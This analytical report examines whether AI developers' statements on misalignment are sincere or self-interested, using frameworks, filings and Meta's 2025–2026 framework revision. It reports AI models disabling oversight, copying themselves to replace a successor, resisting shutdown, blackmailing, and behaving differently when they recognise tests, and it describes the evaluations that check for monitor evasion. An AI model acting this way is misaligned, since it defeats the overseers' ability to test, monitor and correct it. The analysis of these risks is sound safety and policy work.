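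The choice of question also matters for AI companies. A developer can honestly test whether its model helps people make biological weapons and report the results accurately, but never test whether the model evades oversight. Its report would be true but would still give a reassuring picture of a risk that nobody had examined. The medical figures cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in AI, where far fewer studies exist and developers run many of the important tests themselves.

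### Selection

Unlike self-serving bias, selection doesn't require anyone's judgement to shift. Building a frontier model means raising a great deal of money and moving quickly, and both are easier for someone who thinks the danger is small. Investors may prefer a founder without doubts, and managers may promote an engineer who ships the product over one who asks for another month of tests.

Suppose that equal numbers of worried and unworried people could lead an AI company, and that each must clear three hurdles: deciding to build at full speed, getting funded, and staying in charge while rivals race. If the unworried are twice as likely to clear each one, there will be eight unworried leaders for every worried one, and those eight will still hold the opinion they started with. The factor of two is invented, but even a modest advantage at each hurdle would multiply in the same way.

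Selection also affects who speaks for a laboratory. A large laboratory employs scientists with a range of sincere views, and its executives choose which of them speak to reporters and lawmakers. Zuckerberg, for example, did not have to persuade LeCun of anything before bringing him to dinner with Musk. Founders similarly shape the views of the whole staff through hiring.

Selection can also let self-interest shape a company's position when its executives were sceptical before there was any money in it, a point often made in their defence. Zuckerberg, for instance, dismissed the danger long before Llama, which is evidence that Llama didn't change his mind. But a more worried founder might have built a different company, or might have slowed down and lost ground to someone like Zuckerberg.

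### The interests of those who warn

Both mechanisms apply to the companies and researchers who call misalignment a central danger. A safety researcher's salary, grants and standing depend on other people taking the problem seriously. Anthropic's reputation for caution is also good for its business. Employees who spend their days looking for dangerous behaviour, among colleagues who do the same, could come to overestimate the danger without the deliberate exaggeration that critics assume when they call Anthropic's warnings hype.

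Anthropic probably attracts and keeps people with a particular combination of beliefs. People who consider loss of control a fantasy have less reason to choose Anthropic over a rival, and people who think nobody should build frontier AI will not join or will leave. Those who remain tend to think that AI is dangerous enough to need a careful developer and safe enough for that developer to keep building it.

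The second of those beliefs is the more suspect, because salaries and shares at Anthropic depend on it directly. Anthropic's interest in the warnings is mixed, since they may attract staff and investors but also invite regulation and lawsuits. A sceptical company's interests usually conflict less, since believing that the danger is small makes it easier to release weights, raise money and oppose new rules. This gives some reason to expect self-interest to influence belief more at Meta than at Anthropic, though nobody has measured the effect at either company.

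### What sincerity leaves open

A sincere executive is not lying, but his interest may still have influenced him, as it did the student plaintiffs, who were also sincere. Finding that someone has an interest in a belief does not show that the belief is false, however. The judge in the motorcycle case awarded $30,560. In the first experiment, the plaintiffs overestimated that figure by about $8,400 and the defendants underestimated it by about $6,100, so both sides were biased but the defendants were somewhat closer. Nobody could have worked out the right answer just from knowing who had which role. They would have had to read the case papers, just as the arguments about misalignment have to be judged on their own evidence.

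A more useful question is whether a company would have said the same thing if its interest had been different. The experimenters could answer this because they assigned interests at random. Nobody can do that with a real company such as Meta, so any answer about one has to come from less reliable comparisons between firms or over time.

Self-interest can work through self-serving bias, in which a person would have reached another view without the incentive, or through selection, in which an organization with different interests would have chosen someone else to speak for it. LeCun kept his views after he left Meta, which suggests that Meta's pay was not what kept him convinced, although his new company also has a stake in them. Selection could operate even if his views never changed. Had Facebook wanted to warn the world about AI in 2013, it might have hired a different scientist to run its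 laboratory, and LeCun could have held the same opinions at New York University.

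## Tests that could separate the explanations

The five explanations imply different responses when a company's circumstances change. The table shows how a company that has called misalignment speculative would respond if a single explanation fully accounted for its position.

| Explanation | Release strategy changes | Law changes | Market position changes | Staff change | Scientific evidence changes |
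|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere technical disagreement | No effect | Writes what the law requires but keeps its opinion | No effect | Changes only if the people who hold the opinion leave | Opinion moves with the evidence |
| Open weights | Takes the risk more seriously once it keeps weights private | Little effect, unless the law restricts open release | No effect | No effect | Little effect while it still publishes weights |
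| Competitive positioning | No effect | Little effect, unless the law would slow the race | Dismisses the risk when behind, less so when ahead | No effect | Little effect while it is behind |
| Avoidance of regulation | No effect | Stays quiet while an admission invites rules, names the risk once silence breaks them | No effect | No effect | Concedes what it can no longer plausibly deny |
| Research culture | No effect | Writes what the law requires but keeps its opinion | No effect | Moves towards the views of the new staff | Moves once the evidence meets its staff's standard |

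The table has no separate row for self-serving bias because its effects would look like those of one of the three commercial explanations. An executive who sincerely holds a view that benefits him financially would still tend to change his mind when the incentive changed. These tests can show whether an incentive affects the views executives express, but not whether anyone is lying.

Circumstances also rarely change one at a time. The European code, California's SB 53 and the incidents of July 2026 all came within about a year, so a developer that revised its policy in 2026 was responding to several changes at once.

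### Weighing a piece of evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

Suppose a company's chief scientist tells an interviewer that misalignment is theoretical. Someone who knows nothing else gives each of the five explanations a 20% chance of being his main reason for saying so. He later leaves for unrelated work, where he gains nothing from the claim, and still repeats it. The numbers in this example are invented.

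| Main reason (invented figures) | Chance he says it in the interview | Probability after the interview | Chance he repeats it after leaving | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere technical disagreement | 90% | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| Research culture | 90% | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| Open weights | 90% | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| Competitive positioning | 90% | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| Avoidance of regulation | 90% | 20% | 30% | 12% |

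The interview doesn't favor any explanation, because each one gave it a 90% chance, and ten more interviews wouldn't either. If he repeats the claim after leaving, that is evidence for sincerity over protecting open weights, because he is 80/30, or about 2.7, times as likely to repeat it if he is sincere. The last column is each 20% multiplied by the chance that he repeats the claim, divided by the sum of those products, 50%. Repeating the claim wouldn't separate sincere disagreement from research culture, because he would still have the same training and friends.

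Most of the quotations people use to argue about Meta and Nvidia, like the interview, fit several explanations. A sincere sceptic, a worried lawyer and a company behind in the race would all approve the sentence "these risks are theoretical". A statement helps separate the explanations only if it would be surprising under at least one of them.

### People whose interests changed

LeCun comes close to the invented scientist. He worked at Facebook, later Meta, from December 2013 to November 2025, and its first LLaMA model appeared in February 2023, so for about nine years his employer had no large language model to give away. He already held his view in those years. He argued with Musk at the 2014 dinner, and in 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for *Scientific American*. The essay made the argument about evolution and the urge to dominate that he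 repeated to TIME in 2023, when Meta had models to defend.

LeCun held the same position after he left. Angelo (2026) reports in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* that in May 2026 he told people not to listen to chief executives about AI because they have "a vested interest" in making their products look powerful. He was mainly attacking forecasts of mass unemployment, but he also complained that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction.

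If Meta's open models had produced LeCun's opinion, it should have hardened around 2023 and softened after 2025. It did neither, which is good evidence that the opinion is his own. The evidence has three weaknesses:

- His new company is betting that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, so he still gains if people agree with him.
- Changing his mind after a decade of public argument would cost him some reputation, whoever employed him.
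- Facebook already had a reason to calm lawmakers in 2014, so even his early statements come from a period when his employer had some interest in them.

He has changed his account of his opponents' motives more than his view of the risk. In 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of seeking regulation that would shut out competitors. In 2026 he accused chief executives of making their products sound powerful. Both accusations could be true, but someone already sure the warnings are wrong will look for a motive behind them and may find a different one each time. His May interview came before the incidents of July 2026, so it does not show how he responds to new evidence.

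Hinton's case, by contrast, gives some support to the commercial explanations. He resigned from Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company, and his public statements then became much more alarming. But he had previously thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and he said that recent language models had changed his mind. His resignation shows that an employer can keep a worried scientist quiet, but it doesn't show that Google had shaped his beliefs, because his evidence and his interests changed within months of each other.

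Altman's interests changed several times while he ran the same company.

| Date | OpenAI's situation | What Altman said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Not yet founded | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
| June 2015 | He was helping to found it | AI will probably end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies" |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT was six months old and Congress was considering rules | Signed the statement on the risk of extinction |
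| November 2023 | One of the most valuable start-ups in the world | Did not think everyone would go extinct |
| September 2024 | Raising billions from investors and opposing SB 1047 | Named the labour market as the only specific downside |
| September 2026 | A leader whose agents had attacked another company | Supported slower development |

Each of these statements suited him at the time. Warning about AI would have helped him when he needed Musk's money and safety-minded researchers, as reassurance would have when he needed investors and feared state regulation. After July 2026 he could hardly deny that AI agents sometimes escape their limits. But he might also have sincerely changed his mind, becoming calmer when ChatGPT mostly did what users asked and more worried when agents attacked a real company.

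The timing slightly favours self-interest. He said people would not go extinct only six months after signing the extinction statement, and nothing in AI research over those months gave a strong reason for reassurance. But the two statements are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can think that preventing it deserves global priority and that it probably won't happen.

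Altman's decision about OpenAI's stock market listing is more informative, because it could cost money. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Altman has since signalled that the company would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks. Sincere concern would explain this, but so would reluctance to list while state attorneys general were asking about the July attack. OpenAI can also still raise money from private investors without listing. Amodei, who has warned more consistently, pressed ahead with Anthropic's listing, so willingness to delay a listing is not a reliable measure of concern.

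### Companies compared

The twelve safety frameworks allow a comparison between companies at a single point in time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who makes the decisions. A score of 100% would mean the highest possible standard on every criterion.

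The table lists these scores alongside each company's release strategy, market position and founding purpose in 2025. The "weights" column covers only language models that the company or its subsidiaries built, and the market positions are approximate.

| Company | Weights | Market position | Founded to build general AI | Covers autonomous behaviour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None published | Leader | Yes | Yes | 34% |
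| OpenAI | Some published | Leader | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Best models published | Small | No | No | 24% |
| Meta | Best models published | Behind | No | No | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Some published | Leader | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Some published | Behind | No | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | None published | Behind | No | Yes | 18% |
| xAI | Some published | Behind | Yes | Yes | 16% |
| Nvidia | Best models published | Supplier | No | No | 16% |
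| Magic | None published | Small | Yes | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | Some published | Small | No | Yes | 10% |
| Cohere | Best models published | Small | No | No | 8% |

The four companies that left out autonomous behaviour are also the only four that published the weights of their best models. This is the strongest pattern in the table and the best cross-company evidence for the open-weights explanation. It also holds among the seven companies whose founders did not set out to build general AI. Those seven are the same four plus Amazon, Microsoft and Naver, which covered autonomous behaviour and kept at least their best models closed.

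If the four omissions had fallen at random among the twelve companies, the chance of this exact match would be 1 in 495. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because someone who already knows the answers can easily define a category that fits them. Microsoft could also count as an open developer, since its best-known models of its own, the small Phi models, had open weights. Including it raises the chance that all four omissions fall among the open developers to about 1%. Including every company that had published any language model's weights raises it to 25%.

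None of the four companies was founded to build general AI, and none led the market. A company with weaker models gives up less by publishing them and has better reason to think they could not escape human control. Weak models could therefore explain both the open release and the omission at G42 and Cohere, without either causing the other.

Separating these possibilities would require a company that combines the traits differently, such as one that was founded to build general AI and publishes its best models. DeepSeek fits, since its founder has said that general AI is its goal, but it is not among the twelve companies. Three two-valued traits make eight possible combinations, and twelve companies are too few to provide enough cases of each to compare. The companies also read one another's frameworks and hire one another's staff, so they are not independent observations.

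Cohere, unusually, gave a reason for its omission. It said that studies of whether models might act autonomously or copy themselves were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lacked clear threat models. This is the mild claim that methods are too immature to measure the risk. Most other companies said little about why they had excluded a risk. Stelling and colleagues gave only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 more than 10% for explaining their exclusions. All five explanations predict an unexplained omission, just as they predict the interview in the invented example.

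Covering a risk in a framework also committed companies to little. The eight that covered autonomous behaviour averaged 20%, and the four that did not averaged 17%. The gap is partly an artefact of the scoring, since Stelling and colleagues graded whole frameworks rather than their treatment of misalignment. But the companies also scored poorly on misalignment. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Google DeepMind named misalignment but described its thresholds as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and did not say what level of risk it would accept. xAI named loss of control and scored 5% for its treatment of risks in general.

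Companies that took opposite public positions on misalignment made fairly similar promises about it. In 2025, Meta and Google DeepMind differed mostly in what they acknowledged.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42 write the framework they ranked third. AI Lab Watch, which considered research and other practices as well as written commitments, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas Stelling and colleagues scored them almost equally.

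### Securities filings

An executive who is wrong in an interview usually faces few consequences. But in the United States, investors can sue a company if its share prospectus misstates or omits something important, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Companies therefore list what could go wrong as risk factors. According to The Jerusalem Post, these lists alert investors and help protect the company from later lawsuits, and a company can list an outcome without expecting it.

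This incentive is the opposite of the one in negligence law. A company worried about a regulator or an injured person may want to say nothing about loss of control, while a company worried about its shareholders will want to mention it. Mentioning it is an easy precaution, so it is weak evidence of what the company believes.

Anthropic's filings are the fullest example. In September 2026, news organisations saw a draft prospectus in which the company warned of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. In the public version, filed in October, 93 of 335 pages dealt with risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic wrote that its models could "resist shutdown" and use blackmail to stay in operation. It added that when its models help to build their successors, they could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect or fix. According to Hindustan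 Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic also admitted in the draft that its models may recognise when staff are testing them, which significantly limits its ability to judge whether they are safe.

The admission about testing is stronger evidence than the general warning because it identifies a specific weakness in Anthropic's own methods, and a plaintiff could quote it after an accident. Honest staff and cautious lawyers would explain its inclusion better than a desire to sound powerful would.

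If Anthropic talked about extinction to promote itself, it should have done so most prominently in the document that offered its shares to investors. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the opposite had happened. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also noted that Anthropic described AI that builds its successors as central to its business and said it would lose to rivals without such AI.

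This is only moderate evidence against the theory that the warnings are marketing. Lawyers write most of a prospectus, and The Information quotes Renée Jones, a former senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, saying that companies and their advisers are generally very cautious at this stage. Zitelmann, in *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions*, describes a prospectus as both a protection against lawsuits and a marketing document. The State of AI, a commentary site, argued before the public filing that Anthropic would suffer either way. Hostile lawyers and senators could quote the prospectus if it described the danger as Anthropic's staff did, and one of Anthropic's alignment leads would be on record contradicting it if it played the danger down.

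SpaceX is a useful comparison because it owns xAI and its chief executive has warned about AI for longer than Amodei has. When it listed in June 2026, risk factors took up 38 of the 277 pages in its filing, half Anthropic's share, though SpaceX is also a rocket and satellite company. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that the company warned investors about chatbot modes that produce franker or harsher answers. xAI added these modes on purpose and users choose to switch them on, so the warning is not about misalignment.

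Outsiders thought SpaceX had told investors too little about xAI. According to the advocacy group Encode AI, former OpenAI employees wrote to investors before the listing about "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor safety record. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that a shareholder group complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the filing omitted the departure of xAI's co-founders. Musk's personal warnings were therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly his company would discuss its AI business with investors.

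In its annual report for 2024, filed a few days before its first safety framework, Meta warned investors that it might have no insight into, or control over, what other people did with the models it released. It mentioned cyberattacks and illegal content among the possible results. Like the framework, the report listed harms that people would cause, so Meta's lawyers and safety staff focused on the same kind of harm. One would expect this whether the company sincerely ranked misuse first or had settled on one message.

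Nvidia describes AI to investors much as Huang does. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company wrote that "AI is still software running on chips" and that it appears intelligent because computers can now reason, plan and use tools. This passage is in the promotional part of the report, not the risk factors. In a copy of the risk factors on TipRanks, a financial data site, Nvidia lists "the responsible use of AI" between environmental rules and cryptocurrency among the areas of law it must comply with, which treats AI as a source of compliance costs. In earlier annual reports, it also warned that AI products with unintended consequences could damage its reputation. That warning is broad enough to include misalignment, though it doesn't name it.

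A survey of large companies shows how little can be inferred from such silence. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. The documents were collected early in 2026 and included an annual report from each company. Of the 13 companies among the largest 100 that developed general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. No company outside the information sector acknowledged misalignment, so none of the chip manufacturers in the sample did. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither had listed its shares.

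If 85% of large AI developers do not mention misalignment, silence from any one of them is weak evidence of its motives. Suppose a company hiding its concern would certainly stay silent, and a company with nothing to hide would stay silent 85% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.85, or about 1.2, which would raise a 50% suspicion to 54%.

Misalignment is not the only risk missing from many companies' filings. Saeri and colleagues compared the risks companies acknowledged with 272 experts' severity ratings and found no correlation. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI might concentrate power, or that competition might lead developers to neglect safety, although experts rated both among the most severe risks. Discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, which can already lead to lawsuits or regulatory action, were among the risks companies mentioned most. Companies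 seem to report the risks that could cost them money soon, which would keep misalignment out of many filings whatever executives thought of it.

### Court records, testimony and whistleblowers

Private documents are better evidence than public ones because their writers did not expect outsiders to read them. In the invented example, a private memo describing misalignment as theoretical would be evidence that the developer was sincere, while one describing it as urgent would be evidence of concealment.

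Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some of these documents public. In a May 2015 email, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should therefore do it first. The email matched the worried tone of Altman's blog post from three months earlier, which makes it less likely that the post was insincere. But Musk was already known to fear AI and Altman wanted his support, so Altman had a reason to sound worried in private too.

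Authors who sued Meta over the use of their books to train Llama similarly obtained messages between its AI staff, and the court released many of them in early 2025. The messages that attracted attention concerned pirated books and the company's determination to match OpenAI's GPT-4. They support the idea that competition weighed heavily on the people who built Llama. A lawsuit over damage caused by an AI agent would give lawyers a reason to request documents about loss of control, which a copyright case does not.

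Testimony under oath may not be a stronger test than an interview. At a hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity back to him and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world" and the technology could "go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, though he signed the statement about it two weeks later.

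The oath probably made little difference to that answer. Prosecutors can charge a witness who lies about a fact, but they can hardly show that a forecast such as "this risk is theoretical" was a lie. Lawmakers would learn more by asking what a company has tested, what it found and who saw the results. A false answer to those questions could be a crime, and colleagues could contradict it.

Whistleblowers can provide evidence that contradicts a developer's public statements, though they often have to give something up to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' shares. In June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google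 DeepMind called for protection for staff who warn the public about AI risks.

Nobody from Meta was among the thirteen. Meta's staff may have seen nothing alarming, or Meta may have employed fewer people to look for misalignment, leaving fewer who could report it. The absence of a whistleblower is more reassuring at a company with a large alignment team than at one without.

### Spending on alignment

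A company that thinks misalignment is dangerous should pay people to work on it, and spending is harder to fake than a statement. The available figures are few and use different bases:

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20% promised | Computing power it had secured by July 2023, for research on aligning superintelligence |
| OpenAI | 1% to 2% alleged | Computing power its alignment team received, according to Florida's lawsuit |
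| Anthropic | About 6% | Computing power for AI research that went to safety work in one sample week in July 2026 |

Anthropic's figure excludes the computing power that serves its customers, so safety's share of its total computing spending is probably smaller. The figure also covers only one week, which may be unrepresentative, and the company chose which work to count as safety. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus described safety work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns but gave no spending figure. Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing, according to the Los Angeles Times. Meta and Nvidia report research and development as a single total, so their accounts do not show what they spend on alignment.

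The 6% shows that Anthropic's concern is more than talk, but it is a modest share for a company that tells investors its technology might threaten humanity. It is also far below what OpenAI promised in 2023, although OpenAI sounded more reassuring than Anthropic by the end of that year. Neither company's spending is simply proportional to the strength of its warnings.

Alignment spending would be ambiguous evidence of concern even with better accounts, because much alignment research makes models follow instructions more reliably, and customers pay for that. Zuckerberg's argument that laboratories which neglect alignment will fall behind implies that even a company with no fear of losing control should invest in it. Concern would show in spending on work with no obvious commercial return, such as testing whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators, or keeping a profitable model off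 the market while staff investigate a result they don't understand.

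## Meta's framework before and after April 2026

Meta is a useful case because it changed its written position. Its first safety framework, dated 3 February 2025, left out loss of control, and its second, dated 7 April 2026, included it. It is hard to tell why, because Meta's staff, legal duties, release strategy and models all changed in the fourteen months between them.

### What the 2025 text covered

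Meta wrote its first framework to keep a promise it made at the Seoul summit. The company started with six outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked back to the steps that could produce them. Three were cyber harms: an automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network, the discovery and use of previously unknown flaws in popular software, and large-scale fraud. The other three concerned the spread of known chemical or biological weapons to people of varying skill, and the creation of new biological weapons.

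Every one of these outcomes requires a person who wants to do harm, because Meta defined a threat scenario as an account of how "different threat actors" might use a model to bring about a catastrophe. This definition excluded harm that a model caused without anyone directing it, however likely that harm was. The 2026 text instead defines a threat scenario in terms of real-world events and includes threat actors only "as relevant", a change that was necessary for the framework to cover loss of control.

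Meta's 2025 framework treated deception by models and automated AI research as complications in measuring misuse. Meta said it would account for deception when it judged test results, and for automated AI research when it estimated how far someone might improve a model's dangerous abilities. Both are central to the 2026 section on loss of control.

Critics noticed this gap at the time. Three days after Meta released the framework, the Center for AI Policy wrote in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that it was strange for Meta to ignore how agents could lead to catastrophe when experts expected agents to be a major trend of the year.

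### Did loss of control fail Meta's criteria?

Meta included only risks that met four criteria. The last column of the table is a judgement about whether loss of control would have met them in February 2025.

| Criterion | What Meta required | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path, with at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate | Arguable |
| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | Met, if the system is powerful enough |
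| Net new | Existing tools could not produce the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Met |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm that nobody can feasibly remedy | Met if people cannot regain control |

Loss of control meets the novelty criterion because it cannot happen without an advanced AI system, and a permanent loss of control is irremediable by definition. A sceptic could seriously dispute only its plausibility, and Meta had set that bar fairly low. It required a scenario that testers could simulate, not one that anybody had observed. Apollo Research's self-copying experiments of December 2024 were contrived, but they simulated a step towards loss of control. OpenAI's framework had included a category for model autonomy since December 2023.

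Meta said it left out "theoretical risks" because the technology it was actually building might not plausibly present them. That reason was stricter than Meta's own criterion. It would also have excluded weapons, since Meta wrote in the same document that its listed outcomes did not reflect what its models could currently do. Of the abilities its models lacked, Meta was prepared to plan for hacking and weapons skills but not autonomy.

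Urgency might justify the difference, though it depends on likelihood and timing, which none of the four criteria covers. Meta called cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons the most urgent outcomes, and someone who thinks terrorists using AI are a nearer danger than a runaway model could consistently prioritise those outcomes. Loss of control probably did not fail Meta's criteria in 2025. Meta seems to have ruled it out on other grounds before applying them.

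### How the 2026 text brings it in

Meta kept the four criteria almost word for word. The main change is to the novelty criterion, which now compares an outcome with what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI", so Meta can no longer discount a danger because a rival's model already poses it. But Meta's definition of an uplift study, an experiment on how much a model helps people, still gives the comparison group existing AI models.

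In its 2026 framework, Meta dropped the phrase "theoretical risks" and wrote that its approach directs effort to the highest-priority risks "while enabling systematic evaluation of emergent, less substantiated risks". It kept its remark that experts disagree considerably about how AI will develop and how soon. Meta recorded the addition of loss of control in the change log but did not give a reason there.

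Meta's definition of loss of control covers only cases that people cannot feasibly reverse, and only AI systems with "potential for significant real-world impact". Meta looked for the means of control that would have to fail before a disaster, rather than trying to list the possible disasters, and found that many of the routes to disaster involve the same few failures. This makes the risk much easier to test, because evaluators can check whether a model can fool a test or get past a monitor without having to simulate a catastrophe.

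Meta connects a broken monitor to catastrophe through an assumption in a footnote. It assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" because it is not realistic to expect a system outside human control always to perform as intended. The reasoning is that risk accumulates over time. If such a system had a hypothetical 2% chance each year of doing something catastrophic, the chance that it had done so at least once would be about 64% after 50 years (1 − 0.98^50) and about 87% after 100.

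A sceptic could accept this assumption, because it leaves open how likely people are to lose control in the first place. It is still far from Meta's position in 2025, when the company declined to spend effort on the subject.

Meta set out two outcomes, each with two ways of happening, and tests for them in two stages.

| | Losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment | Losing the ability to monitor a model in operation |
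|---|---|---|
| How it could happen | AI speeds up AI development until testing cannot keep pace, or a model behaves differently in tests and in use | A model disables or corrupts its monitors, or adapts its behaviour to evade them |
| Initial tests | Finishing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more; deliberately underperforming when asked to | Carrying out a competing side task without doing the main task much worse |
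| Harder tests | Doing the work of a senior research engineer; recognising tests and adapting to them undetected | Finding the monitors and bypassing them undetected |

A model that passes none of the initial tests is rated "moderate or lower" and needs no special safeguards against loss of control. If a model passes any of them, it goes on to the harder tests, where Meta treats it as able to evade detection unless evaluators can rule that out with reasonable confidence.

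Meta also considers how a model tends to behave, and published two example limits. A model should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether it stays honest under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. It should take harmful actions, such as blackmail or sabotage, in at most 50% of runs on Agentic Misalignment, Anthropic's test with simulated companies. Both limits are lenient. Meta describes them as illustrative and open to revision, and applies them only to models that reach certain levels of ability.

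### Easier to trigger, softer in response

The same revision changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold, for every risk.

| Rating | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

The standard for the upper ratings is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which is easier to meet than the old standard of whether it could "uniquely enable" one. The Center for AI Policy had complained that the old standard left it unclear whether a model counted if another model could do the same.

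Meta's response softened less than the labels suggest. In 2025, Meta promised to pause work on a critical model while it investigated, but allowed itself to resume once it had adequate safeguards. In 2026, it promised to continue only if validated safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The main difference is that the default was to halt work and is now to continue it under certain conditions.

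Competition could explain the softening, since a company trying to catch up with rivals has less to lose by naming a new risk if doing so cannot force it to halt development. The law could explain it equally well, because SB 53 makes it a violation for a developer to break its own framework, which turned "stop development" from a voluntary promise into one that California could enforce.

### The first model tested under the new text

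Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day after the date on its new framework, and kept the model's weights private. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the same day as the launch, Meta wrote that it was testing how models perform with greater autonomy because they were becoming more advanced, and that its evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous ability to pose those risks.

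Meta published the evidence three weeks later in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The rating for loss of control, "moderate or lower", rested mainly on the model's limited capabilities. The model solved 42.9% of a set of software problems that take a person more than an hour, below Meta's warning level of roughly 50%. It won a medal in 15.8% of its attempts at machine-learning competitions, below the warning level of 60%, and usually stopped after about four of the 24 hours allowed. It also had difficulty pursuing a hidden objective without doing its main task worse.

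Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of runs on the Agentic Misalignment test, just under Meta's 50% limit. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 51.4%, would have failed, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta published the limit on the day it launched the model, so it may already have known the score when it set the limit. Meta pointed out that Muse Spark could not act as an autonomous agent in the company's chatbot, so the test concerned later products.

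Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, found that it tried to disable oversight at significant rates when it had a strong goal and the means to do so. When researchers strongly prompted it to achieve a goal and told it that a successor would replace it, it often copied itself to the successor's server and took the successor's place. The model recognised that it was being evaluated more often than any other model Apollo had seen. Its good results were therefore hard to interpret, because in its reasoning it often attributed its honesty to being tested.

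Meta followed this up and found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had changed its behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or affected the launch. Meta conceded that a sophisticated enough model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out. Yet the framework was written partly to catch models that perform differently in tests.

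These disclosures suggest that Meta took the new section seriously. A company that wanted only to reassure regulators and customers would have had reason to summarize Apollo's findings in a sentence or omit them. But Meta concluded that artificial scenarios revealed little about real risk, and the results did not delay a product.

Under the new labels, Meta rated Muse Spark "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Until the week of the release, that rating had been labelled "Do not release". Meta then added safeguards, including systems that refuse dangerous requests and watch for persistent misuse, re-rated the model as moderate or lower and released it. Those systems run on Meta's own servers, so they would not have been included if Meta had published the model's weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* gave the same ratings to a version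 that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents.

### What changed between the two texts

The table lists the changes that could have led Meta to rewrite its framework, and the explanation that each one would support.

| Date | Change | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 2025 | Researchers publish MASK and Agentic Misalignment | Sincere disagreement, answered by evidence |
| Throughout 2025 | Coding agents work for longer without help | Sincere disagreement, answered by evidence |
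| June and July 2025 | Alexandr Wang arrives as chief AI officer, and Meta recruits heavily from OpenAI and other rivals | Research culture |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg says Meta must be careful about what it open-sources | Open weights |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, in force from January 2026 | Avoidance of regulation |
| November 2025 | LeCun leaves | Sincere disagreement or research culture |
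| By April 2026 | Meta has a director of alignment and risk | Research culture |
| April 2026 | Meta launches Muse Spark without its weights | Open weights |

The table has no row for competition because Meta trailed its rivals both before and after the revision. If trailing them had been the main reason for omitting the risk, Meta should have kept omitting it. This is fairly strong evidence against competition as the main cause, though competition may still have influenced the wording of the thresholds.

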